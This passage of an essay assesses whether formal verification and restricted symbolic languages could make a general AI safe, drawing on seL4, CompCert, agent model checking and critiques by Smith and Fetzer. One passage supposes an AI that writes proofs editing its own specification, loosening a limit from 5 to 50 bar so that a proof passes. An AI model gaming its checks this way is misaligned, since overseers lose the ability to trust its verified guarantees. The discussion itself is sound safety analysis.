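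But people can be confident about how the game will end. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose you assign a probability to each legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

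If Deep Blue makes a move that you gave a 1 per cent chance, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you thought, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably just picked a bad move at random. Knowing Deep Blue's goal and how good it is at achieving it therefore gives you information that your forecasts of its individual moves leave out.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* similarly compares Kasparov with an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". An amateur guessing the next move would choose the best one they could find, whichever of the two was playing, but would still expect Kasparov to win.

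Even a superhuman player cannot surprise people in a game like noughts and crosses, where they already know the best way to play. In harder domains, people can confidently predict the outcome only if they know both the player's goal and its ability. They knew both for Deep Blue, because its programmers had written the goal and anyone could look at its results. Establishing that an AGI has a particular goal is itself difficult, because it requires predicting what the AGI will work towards.

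Knowing that a planner will reach its goal also reveals little about what else it will do on the way. This hardly matters in chess, where only the result counts, but a passenger who is sure that a driver will reach the airport may still want to know whether they will stop at red lights.

### What a restricted language gives up

Designers can avoid undecidable cases by restricting which programs they write, as chip-makers do, and some restrictions exclude almost nothing useful. For example, people have checked that the Collatz program stops for every starting number up to 2⁷¹. If the program accepts only numbers of up to 64 bits, it is certain to stop, and few users will need larger numbers.

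Designers can also restrict the language they write the rules in. Datalog is a logic language for databases that, in its basic form, can't create new objects such as numbers or lists. Suppose the hospital has 100 rooms and we have a list of which ones share a door. Two Datalog rules are enough to work out where the robot can go.

1. If a door joins room X to room Y, the robot can get from X to Y.
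2. If the robot can get from X to Y and a door joins Y to Z, the robot can get from X to Z.

There are only 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible facts of the form "the robot can get from X to Y". Each step either adds one of these or finds nothing to add, so the program must stop after adding at most 10,000 facts. The order in which the engine applies the rules does not affect the result. The same reasoning works for any set of basic Datalog rules, so nobody has to inspect a program to know that it will stop.

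However, the restriction prevents Datalog from creating new objects such as lists. Datalog can establish that the robot can reach the ward, but it can't write out routes of arbitrary length, because a route is a list. For the same reason, it can't express the program for joining lists or the universal rule that Devienne and his colleagues found. Letting the rules create new objects makes lists and routes possible again, but it removes the guarantee that every program stops.

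Basic Datalog also only adds facts. Once it has derived that the robot is travelling to the charger, it can't withdraw that fact when the robot turns round. *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* describes Statelog, which adds states to Datalog to handle rules that change the data. The paper also notes that more expressive languages generally take more computation to run.

Such languages are limited in what they can compute, even with some useful additions. When Datalog includes "not" and the objects have an order, the standard versions can answer exactly the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of data. No fixed set of rules in these versions can always work out who can force a win in chess on boards of every size, because mathematicians have proved that the time needed grows exponentially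 as the board gets larger. A program in such a language could still play chess by following rules of thumb.

Nobody knows whether a general intelligence could work within these limits. People rarely solve problems perfectly either, so the limit on computation might matter less than it seems. Being unable to create new lists, plans or concepts looks more serious. Cyc's builders chose a language about as expressive as English, which suggests that they found simpler ones inadequate for common sense. Designers could use a restricted language for the most dangerous decisions and a richer one for everything else, but the guarantee would then cover only the restricted part. It would also lapse whenever the system wrote itself a rule outside the restrictions. A program like Lenat's EURISKO, which changed its own heuristics, might do this.

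A restricted language doesn't prevent rules from interacting badly, either. The delivery robot has fewer than 3,000 possible combinations of activity, battery level, position and urgency, and its two rules still fail. Because the system is so small, a computer can check every combination and find the failure.

### Ruling acts out instead of foretelling them

Safety may not require predicting most of what a machine does. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a beginner playing against a modern chess program. The beginner can't imagine all the moves the program might make, but can be sure it won't reach out and upset the board. The beginner doesn't need to understand the program to be sure of this, because the program can only output moves.

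Designers can apply the same idea to the robot by adding a final check between the rules and the wheels, such as one that blocks any movement away from the charger while the battery is below 20 per cent. They can add this check without having noticed that the rules conflict. When rule 2 fires, the robot stands still for a minute instead of driving back towards the ward. Even if standing still uses as much power as driving, the robot reaches the charger after five minutes with 14 per cent of its battery left.

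The medicine still doesn't arrive. Suppose the battery gains 2 per cent for each minute at the charger. Three minutes later it reaches 20 per cent, so the check allows the robot to leave. After 10 metres the battery is down to 19 per cent, and rule 1 sends the robot back. It charges for a minute, sets off again, and repeats this forever. The check guarantees that the battery never goes flat, as its designers wanted, but that doesn't ensure that the robot does anything useful.

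The check also blocks the best plan, even if a better set of rules found it. When the trouble began, the robot could have driven on to the ward in three minutes and then returned to the charger in six, arriving with 10 per cent of its battery left. Designers could lower the limit to allow for such cases, but they would then have to predict which cases are safe, and the check was meant to make such predictions unnecessary.

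Ruling out acts works best when a machine can affect the world in only a few ways. A chess program outputs moves, and the robot turns its wheels. A general intelligence that could send messages, write software and hire people would have far more ways to cause the same harm. Its designers could still block particular acts, such as sending a message without approval, but someone would then have to judge each message's likely effects.

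## What can be proved about a symbolic program

A block like the robot's battery check helps only if the code applies it every time. Testers can try thousands of cases and still miss one where the code skips it, but a proof can cover every case.

### A proof about a valve

A controller should open a valve on a gas tank only when the pressure reading is below 5 bar. Its program starts with the valve closed and then does one of three things in each cycle.

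1. If a new reading below 5 bar arrives, it stores the reading and then opens the valve.
2. If a new reading of 5 bar or more arrives, it closes the valve and then stores the reading.
3. If no new reading arrives, it changes nothing.

The specification is that whenever the valve is open, the stored reading is below 5 bar. We can prove this by showing that it is an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no cycle can make false.

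The valve starts closed, and the specification restricts only open valves, so the specification holds at the start. If it holds after one cycle, it also holds after the next, whatever the input. If a reading below 5 arrives, the valve ends up open and the stored reading is below 5. If a reading of 5 or more arrives, the valve ends up closed. If no reading arrives, the valve and the stored reading stay as they were, so they still meet the specification. By induction, the specification holds after every cycle.

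If each reading is a 32-bit number, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible sequences of ten readings. Nobody could test them all, but the proof uses three cases to cover them and all longer sequences.

The proof also depends on details that are easy to get wrong, such as the order of steps. If the program stored a reading of 7 before closing the valve, the valve would briefly be open with a stored reading above 5.

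The specification doesn't mention the age of the reading. If the sensor stopped sending readings, the valve could stay open for a year and still meet the specification. Designers could add a requirement that the valve close when the reading is more than ten cycles old. The program would then need a counter, and the proof would need a second invariant, that the counter always equals the reading's age. In larger programs, finding such extra invariants is much of the work of writing a proof.

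### What it cost to verify a kernel

The best-known verified program of substantial size is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a single bug can compromise the whole system. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the proof that seL4's code does only what its specification allows. The researchers first proved that a detailed design matched an abstract specification, and then that the C code matched the design.

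| Item | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| Kernel code | about 10,000 lines |
| All proofs and specifications by 2014 | 480,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proving that the code meets its specification | 20.5 person-years, including 9 on general tools |
| Estimate for writing and verifying a similar kernel | 8 person-years |

The proof took about nine times as much work as developing the kernel. In the first stage, 80 per cent of the effort went into establishing invariants. But the total cost was $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a lower level of certified assurance.

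Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. The earlier stage had exposed deeper flaws in the design, such as operations that broke an invariant halfway through, as storing the 7 too early would.

Later proofs took less work because they could build on the first one. Klein and colleagues needed only about seven person-months to prove that seL4 stops one program from changing another's data without permission. They could reason about the short abstract specification because whatever they proved about it would also be true of the code.

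The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found the verified code violating its specification. Over the same period, small defects turned up in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says the proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as the formal model describes, and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover leaks through timing.

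Updating a proof after a code change can take much longer than making the change. Klein and colleagues added one small feature in a day and needed about a week to update the proof. A larger set of features took several person-months to build and one and a half to two person-years to re-verify. That much work would be impractical for a system that learned something new every minute, unless the new knowledge were data for a program that stayed the same.

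### Where bugs survived

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. Researchers tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs and checks whether they give the same results under different compilers. They found bugs in all eleven. CompCert's wrong results came from the part that first processes the source code, which its developers had not verified at the time.

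CompCert's verified core did much better. The researchers report finding bugs in the middle stages of every compiler except CompCert, in a passage that seL4 quotes. By early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong results, after about six years of processor time.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers.

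| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed because it assumed that each request would arrive in one piece. |
| Verification tools | 3 | One tool could accept an incorrect program. |
| Specifications and tests | 2 | A specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice. |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

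The protocols are the rules by which the computers agree on the data, and they are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including a specific search for protocol bugs. They point out that the three systems were research prototypes and that 16 bugs is a small sample. But their results agree with the evidence from CompCert and seL4. The proofs removed the bugs they were supposed to remove, and the remaining bugs were in what the proofs had left out or assumed.

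### When machines write the proofs

The effort needed to verify seL4 was measured before AI systems could write long formal proofs. If a proof checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote it is reliable.

The figures for seL4 give an upper limit on how much labour machine-written proofs could save. Klein and colleagues spent about half a person-year on the specifications and 11 on the proofs in their correctness work, not counting general tools. If machines had written all the proofs, people would still have had to write the specifications, but they would have done less than a tenth of the work.

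The saving would be smaller if people had to help the machine. The seL4 team changed the kernel's design many times to make it easier to verify, and they needed its designers to judge how each change would affect the kernel's speed.

Machine-written proofs would also make the specification the main source of failures. If an AI could edit the valve's specification, it might change "below 5 bar" to "below 50 bar" to make a proof possible. The checker would accept the proof because it would be valid for the changed specification. People would have to control the specification and read it carefully, which is easy for one line about a valve but hard for a statement of everything a general intelligence should never do.

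### A sound engine with false axioms

Engineers rarely verify a whole system. CICS is often cited as a major application of formal methods, but its developers applied them to only about a tenth of the system, as Bowen and Hinchey note in a passage that MIRI quotes. With a symbolic AGI, the obvious place to start would be the inference engine, because people know what it should do. Every conclusion it draws should follow from the axioms in the knowledge base, a property logicians call soundness.

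The proof for a simple engine has the same structure as the proof for the valve. The invariant is that every statement in the store follows from the axioms. At the start, the store contains only the axioms. When the engine uses "if A, then B" to add B, both the rule and A are already in the store, so both follow from the axioms, and so does B. The argument is equally short for three rules and for 25 million, and it still holds after people add rules.

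This is an advantage over a neural network. One could prove that a network's code multiplies its matrices correctly, but that wouldn't show that its answers follow from anything it had learned.

Soundness would be harder to prove for an engine like Cyc's. Each of its more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners would need its own proof, or would have to output its steps for a checker to verify. Cyc's rules also have exceptions, so many of its conclusions don't strictly follow from its axioms. Designers would need a looser definition of soundness for those conclusions.

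A soundness proof doesn't establish that the axioms are true. Suppose someone gives the pump controller the rule "if the sump is full, the cellar is on fire". A sound engine will then conclude that the cellar is on fire whenever the sump fills, and the soundness proof will still be valid. An engine that never concludes anything is also sound, so the proof doesn't show that the system will detect a real fire either.

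### What one contradiction can do

A contradiction in the knowledge base causes a stranger problem. Suppose it contains both "the valve is open" and "the valve is not open", perhaps because two sensors disagree. In classical logic, the engine can then derive the following.

1. The valve is open.
2. Therefore the valve is open or the tank is empty, since an "or" statement needs only one true part.
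3. The valve is not open.
4. Therefore the tank is empty.

Every step is valid, and the argument does not depend on the tank. The engine could prove "the tank is not empty" or "it is safe to release the gas" in the same way. Soundness does not prevent this, because every statement follows from contradictory axioms.

Designers can limit the damage from contradictions by dividing the knowledge base into contexts, as Cyc's builders did, so that the engine never combines a statement in one context with its denial in another. But if a single context contains a contradiction, any statement still follows there in classical logic.

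Paraconsistent logics change the rules of inference so that a contradiction doesn't imply everything. In some of them, a statement can be both true and false. If "the valve is open" is both, then steps 2 and 3 are true even when the tank is full, so step 4 no longer follows. But the kind of inference used in step 4 is often useful. If a leak is in pipe A or pipe B, and it isn't in pipe A, people want the system to conclude that it's in pipe B. Designers would have to forbid that inference, or allow it only where they had reason to think the facts were consistent.

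Many practical rule systems avoid the problem because their engines apply only the rules they are given. The pump controller has no rule that adds "or the tank is empty" to a fact. It could still go wrong by applying both a rule that starts the pump and a rule that stops it.

Software can search for such conflicts in advance. Take these three rules for the valve.

1. If the pressure is low, open the valve.
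2. If maintenance is in progress, close the valve.
3. If the pressure is low and the tank is full, open the valve.

With three yes-or-no conditions, a program can list all eight combinations. The rules conflict in the two combinations where the pressure is low during maintenance. No rule applies in the two where the pressure isn't low and there is no maintenance. The program can also report that rule 3 is redundant, because rule 1 already covers it.

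Forty true-or-false conditions have about a trillion combinations, although good software can often avoid listing them one by one. No general method can always determine whether a set of axioms in full first-order logic is consistent. A search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may go on forever if there is none. A knowledge base that passes every such check can still be wrong about the world.

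### Proving what an agent will choose

The best evidence that people can verify a symbolic agent's motives comes from British researchers. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues studied machines in which one program makes the decisions and separate control software carries them out. They wrote the decision-making program as an agent with explicit beliefs, goals and plans.

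They didn't try to prove that nothing bad would ever happen, because that would require an accurate model of the world. They aimed to prove that the agent never deliberately makes a choice that it believes to be unsafe. In their notation, this replaces the first of these statements with the second:

□ ¬bad (at every future moment, nothing bad happens)

□ B ¬bad (at every future moment, the agent believes that nothing bad happens)

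They used model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program instead of constructing a proof by induction. They ran the agent's actual code and, each time the agent took in information, tried every combination of the inputs they had chosen to include. The result therefore holds for any combination of those inputs, arriving in any order.

In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. Dennis and colleagues verified that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that the robot will actually find the person, but only with three further assumptions: its sensors are accurate, its motors work, and the person doesn't move. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person might crawl into a square that the robot has already searched.

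A second example used satellite-control software that the group had written in readable code and tested in simulation and on physical models. Model checking still revealed cases that the agent couldn't handle, such as a thruster that breaks again after a successful repair, and the group wrote new plans for them.

The third example was a car's cruise control. Other researchers had already proved that cars following certain rules about safe distances would not collide. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tried to reach the speed limit and to follow the British rules for overtaking. They then verified that the agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. If that belief is always correct, the two results together support a conclusion about real cars.

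Fisher (2015) summed up the approach as verifying "not what system does, but what it tries to do". This is very close to the guarantee about motives that Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for, and it shows that such guarantees are possible for small agents that people have built. For this reason, *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving an autonomous system's executive decisions to symbolic components. It cites an aircraft agent that researchers verified against Britain's Rules of the Air.

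### From a cruise control to a general intelligence

The method was slow even for small agents. When the satellite's thrusters could not fail, the model checker examined only 33 states and took ten seconds. When any of three thrusters could fail, it examined 16,609 states and took an hour and 19 minutes. The group also wanted to show that the satellite would recover from failures and reach its position, but could check this in reasonable time for only one of the thrusters.

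The difficulty is the number of possible combinations of beliefs. The simplest cruise control received four yes-or-no beliefs from its sensors, so there were 16 combinations each time it took in information. A hundred such beliefs would give about 10³⁰. Better software can treat many combinations as one, but we can only conjecture that this would be enough for an agent with millions of beliefs, many of them in concepts it had invented.

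The exact wording of the property also matters. An agent with no beliefs about harm would never do anything it *believes to be harmful*, so it could release the gas without considering whether anyone was nearby and still satisfy the property. The cruise control met a stricter standard, because it had to believe that accelerating *was safe* before it could accelerate. An AGI under the same rule could not act merely because it had no beliefs about harm. But it might rarely be able to conclude that sending a message or hiring a person was safe, and would then do very little.

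For the car, "safe" meant a distance that engineers could calculate. The group has also tried to verify ethical choices, where no such formula exists. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a prototype agent for an unmanned aircraft. The agent ranks its available plans and carries out the most ethical one. They verified that it behaves unethically only when none of its available plans is more ethical. The proof covers how the agent uses the ranking, which people have to supply.

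A model checker can establish that an agent obeys an ethical ranking in every case it explores, but only after someone has decided what the ranking should be, and people may not agree on one. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argue that asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct.

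## Why a proof about code does not guarantee an outcome in the world

The valve controller from the previous section opens the valve only when its stored reading is below 5 bar, and a short proof covers every possible run. Suppose the valve lets gas into a tank that bursts at 12 bar, the pressure rises by 1 bar a minute while the valve is open, and the sensor sticks at 4 bar.

| Minute | Pressure in the tank | Reading | Valve | Specification |
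|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 bar | 4 bar | open | met |
| 4 | 8 bar | 4 bar | open | met |
| 8 | 12 bar (the tank bursts) | 4 bar | open | met |

The proof still holds. A rule that closes the valve when the reading is too old would not have helped, because the stuck sensor keeps sending new readings. The controller would also pass the kind of test Dennis and colleagues set for their agents, since it opened the valve only when it believed the pressure was low.

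### Three ways to burst the tank

Engineers could have proved something closer to what the tank's owner wanted. Suppose the sensor is accurate to within 0.5 bar and sends a reading every second, and the valve closes at once on command. Then filling the tank can't take the pressure much above 5.5 bar. This theorem is about the tank as well as the code, but it has the form

A → G,

where A is the list of assumptions and G is the guarantee. The proof establishes that G follows from A. When the sensor sticks, A is false, and the theorem implies nothing about G.

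When the sensor sticks, the environment model no longer matches the world. The tank can also burst while the sensor works, because the specification doesn't capture what people intended. It only restricts when the valve may be open, so if a fire heats the tank while the valve is closed, the pressure can pass 12 bar without violating the specification. The running machine may also differ from the verified program. If a memory fault changes 7 (0111 in binary) to 3 (0011), the controller will open the valve at 7 bar.

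These gaps need different remedies. A second sensor might show that the first is stuck, but it won't put out a fire, and a more reliable memory chip would help with neither problem.

### Writing down what people want

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives an example of a program that is proven to meet its specification but does not do what its programmer intended. The program is supposed to factor a whole number C, and the specification requires it to produce A and B such that A × B = C. After proving that it does, the programmer enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program always answers 1 and C, which satisfies the specification. The programmer adds a requirement that neither answer be 1, and the next version, which also has a valid proof, answers −1 and −14.

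Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, concluded that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions agree. He wanted his colleagues to call this "relative consistency". He still thought such proofs were useful, because people often find mistakes while trying to write one.

Physical objects are harder to specify than factors. Smith imagined a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. A supplier could meet these terms with a cold plastic bag, or with a refrigerator that fires projectiles when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator would also break the contract if the customer put a hot toaster in it. People use common sense to fill in what a contract leaves out. An AGI might have enough to do the same, but a proof would cover only the written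 terms.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) pointed out that the step from requirements to a program can't be formal, because requirements start out informal and somebody has to use judgement to turn them into a formal program. They also argued that comparing a program with its specification is worthwhile only if people wrote the two independently. But in practice, when the two disagree, programmers adjust one to fit the other. Real specifications are also long. The French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, so a formal specification of it could have contained as many mistakes as the program.

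The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a passage quoted by egdaylight, wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, proving that code meets its requirements does not address the main cause of these accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that complex systems often fail because components that each meet their requirements interact in unexpected ways. Their examples include the Chernobyl accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down.

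People who write specifications can reduce the risk by stating what they want in more than one way. If the factoring specification had also required both answers to lie between 1 and C whenever C has such factors, the programmer would have found both mistakes while attempting the proof. But this only helps if they can think of another way to state what they want.

### A false alarm from the moon

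On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack on the United States because its radar had picked up echoes from the moon. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, the Canadian air marshal in command needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false.

Smith built his argument around this case. The officers had reasons to doubt the warning that were not included in the program. The system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. Nobody had proved the warning program correct, but Smith argued that a proof would probably have made no difference. The designers would have based the specification on the same model of the world as the program, and that model left out the moon.

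Smith described two relationships, one between a program and a model, and one between the model and the world. Verification deals only with the first. Smith thought that nobody had a theory of the second, and that simulations don't supply one, because people build simulations from models too. If the model omits the moon, a program can pass a million simulated attacks and still fail when the moon rises. Every model has to leave things out to be usable, so a more careful designer might have included the moon but would have left out something else.

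The computer scientist Peter Ladkin called Smith's conclusion about verification "drastic". It seems too strong for systems whose surroundings people understand well. Smith accepted that modelling works better in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", such as warehouse stock or the paths of aircraft approaching an airport. Smith contrasted these with negotiation, teaching and anything else that depends on what people decide to do.

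McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, made a similar distinction but was more optimistic. He borrowed it from the philosophy of language, which distinguishes commanding people to do something from getting them to do it. His example is a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification covers the program's messages, such as the rule that it must not clear an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question that can be answered from its text.

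The other specification is that the aircraft land safely. That also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft and the absence of any aircraft that isn't using the system. McCarthy thought people could prove this too, but only within a mathematical theory of how pilots and aircraft behave. Verification would then be a branch of applied mathematics, with the same philosophical problems as any other. His answer to Smith's worry is therefore that the guarantee is only as good as the theory. Engineers have very good theories of aircraft but much worse ones of pilots, so the guarantee is weaker where it depends on what pilots do.

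### Proved systems that attackers broke

For decades, cryptographers have seen systems fail even though the proofs about them were correct. Luke Muehlhauser collected several cases in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013).

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption system with a proof that anyone who could break it could also factor a large number *n*, a task mathematicians assume is very hard. The sender squares the message, divides by *n* and transmits the remainder. The receiver recovers the message using the factors of *n*. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system is much weaker if an attacker can trick the receiver into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice.

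For example, suppose *n* = 77. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends 23, the remainder after dividing by 77. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the receiver's software decrypts 23 as 45 and the attacker sees the result, the attacker subtracts 10 from 45 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, so the attacker learns that 77 is 7 × 11 and can now read every message. If the software returns 10 or 67 instead, the attacker tries again with another number.

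Rabin's proof remains valid, and it explains why the attack works. He had shown that anyone who can decrypt can also factor, and here the receiver was decrypting for the attacker. His model of an attacker didn't include anyone who could get the receiver to do that.

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Earlier researchers had proved that WPA2's "handshake", in which a device and a network agree on an encryption key, keeps that key secret. The attack made a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter that must never repeat under the same key, and the repetition let an attacker decrypt some of the traffic. The attack did not reveal the key, so the proven claim was still true, but the proof did not cover the installation of the key.

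Other attackers have exploited the gap between program and machine by measuring the electricity a computer uses or the radiation it gives off while it encrypts. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007, cryptographers published a "provably secure" signature scheme with a four-page proof, and others broke it two years later because the proof contained an error. Machine-checked proofs make such errors much rarer, but they don't correct an incomplete model of the attacker.

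These cases come from built systems, and they give reason to doubt that a proof could contain a clever machine. Unlike a stuck sensor, an attacker looks for the weakest assumption in a proof.

### Actions with endless conditions

The valve controller can only open and close a valve, so its environment model can be short. A machine with more kinds of action needs a longer one, and McCarthy realised that the list of conditions for an ordinary action to succeed never ends. He called this the qualification problem. In one of his examples, someone can cross a river in a rowing boat if the oars are there, are unbroken, fit the rowlocks, and so on. Bar-Hillel had raised similar objections to the advice taker's trip to the airport, pointing out that the traveller might cancel the flight.

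McCarthy's remedy was to let the machine assume that nothing is wrong unless it has a reason not to. The rule about boats becomes "if this is a boat, and nothing about it is abnormal, it can cross the river". Like a person, the machine can then act without checking for every possible fault.

But the remedy weakens what a proof can establish. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never cancels a conclusion. With McCarthy's rule, the machine concludes that the boat can cross, but withdraws that conclusion if a hole in the boat is added to its facts. Its proof therefore shows that the crossing is reasonable given those facts, which is a good basis for action but does not guarantee that the boat will reach the other side.

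In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to make a program that plans actions avoid harm. Their paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, is named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. It proposes two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the plan from making a given condition false. A "restore" constraint lets the plan disturb a condition as long as the plan restores it by the end.

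To apply these constraints, the planner looks at a description of each action that lists its effects. Suppose a planner runs the gas plant under the constraint that it must not disturb "the tank is below 5 bar". Its task is to clean a pipe, and it has this description of one action:

- **Action:** flush the pipe.
- **Needed first:** the compressor is on.
- **Effect:** the pipe is clean.

Nothing in the description conflicts with the constraint, so the planner can correctly prove that its plan obeys it. But in the real plant, flushing the pipe also forces gas into the tank and raises the pressure by 2 bar. The planner checks the constraint only against the descriptions of the actions, so the constraint can't rule out effects that those descriptions omit.

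Engineers could test the descriptions of a few dozen actions in one plant. A general intelligence that wrote messages, bought equipment and hired people would need descriptions of what those actions do to everyone they affect. Symbolic planning has the real advantage of making such descriptions easier to read. An inspector might notice that the effect on the tank was missing, but only if they already knew about that effect.

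### Whether anyone can verify a running program

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that people can verify algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which he considered causal models of those structures. He wrote that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". The logician Jon Barwise reported in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that the article provoked a large and outraged response.

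Fetzer was attacking claims such as the one by Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, that people can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone. Barwise quoted this too, and a mathematician, Richard Dudley, wrote in to complain that he had left out a qualification, since Hoare had written about executing a program "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the phrase doesn't settle the matter, because "environment" might mean the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Hoare's claim is plausible if he meant the model, but it is false of the physical surroundings.

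Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, thought that the claim that verification is impossible could be refuted in a few lines. If the specification is true whatever happens, one step of logic proves that any program meets it, including a program running on a real machine. This refutes the literal claim, but it would hardly have troubled Fetzer, who cared about specifications that a machine might fail to meet.

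Barwise gave a better reply. He agreed that nobody can prove mathematically that a model fits a physical object, but he pointed out that this is equally true of bridges and satellites, where people still find mathematics useful. The question is how good the model is, and models of computers are better than most because people designed the computers and know how they are supposed to work. Three of Fetzer's critics argued that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter much.

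Barwise thought the serious difficulty was that a proof about a whole computer system needs a model of its surroundings and its users, including what they believe about the program and what they want. He wrote that modelling the computer, or even the solar system, is "a piece of cake" by comparison. This favors Yudkowsky's version of the hope, because it needed proofs about an AGI's motives and not about what happens to people.

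Paulson (2025) argued in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's point counts only against the view that verification can completely replace testing. McCarthy's 1989 draft comes close to this view, since it gives the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test a program on cases. But the same draft lists reasons a verified program can still fail, such as a faulty machine, an inaccurate manual, an incorrect compiler, or a specification that doesn't describe what the customer wanted.

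The developers of seL4 still test it. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification, told Paulson that they test the code that was assumed correct in the proofs, how fast the kernel runs, how it works with other software, and whether its verified functions are the ones people intended.

Testing has its own limits. Paulson points out that a short drive in a car is enough to make a fair guess at how it will handle a steep hill, but software can be like a car that drives beautifully and then explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. A proof can rule out this failure if the model includes leaves, and testing can reveal that they need to be added to the model.

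### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues had a different objection, about why people believe proofs. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a published proof by reading it, retelling it in their own terms, using it and connecting it with other results, which brings errors to light. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so De Millo and colleagues concluded that verification could never earn the same trust.

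"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) predicted that an automatic verifier would never approve a real program, because every large human artefact is imperfect. seL4 and CompCert have shown that this was wrong for programs of about 10,000 lines. The paper also argued that proofs about programs would not earn the trust that theorems do, because people would not read and discuss them. That argument has weakened too. McCarthy answered that researchers had always expected computers to check the proofs, since people would find them too long and dull. A small proof checker that thousands of people use goes through much the same social process as a theorem.

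People still have to read the specification and the assumptions. A warning by De Millo and colleagues also still applies. They feared that people who believe a structure can't fail will remove its safety features, so that when it does fail, it fails completely. They called this the Titanic effect. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, on the grounds that errors "should not occur in verified programs".

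### Proofs against a model of the world

Muehlhauser applied the lesson of cryptography to AGI in 2013. He denied that anyone could build a "provably friendly" AGI in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely certain that a formal definition of friendliness includes everything people care about, or that a long proof contains no mistake. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase. He still wanted proofs, because no other method is as precise, and he suggested that people might need to verify only the top layer of an AGI's control system. He summed up MIRI's message as "If we prove it correct, it might work", adding that without a proof it definitely wouldn't. The cases in his post support the first half of that message, but they don't show that every unproved AGI would fail.

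Ten years later, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a much bolder proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so designers should build safety into the physical, digital and social infrastructure around an AGI as well as into the AGI itself. An AGI would have to carry a proof that it obeys stated requirements, and the hardware would not run it without one. They reasoned that no AGI, however intelligent, could do what is provably impossible. They didn't expect the AGI to start out symbolic, but hoped that interpretability research would reveal what neural networks had learned and that people could then convert it into formal representations.

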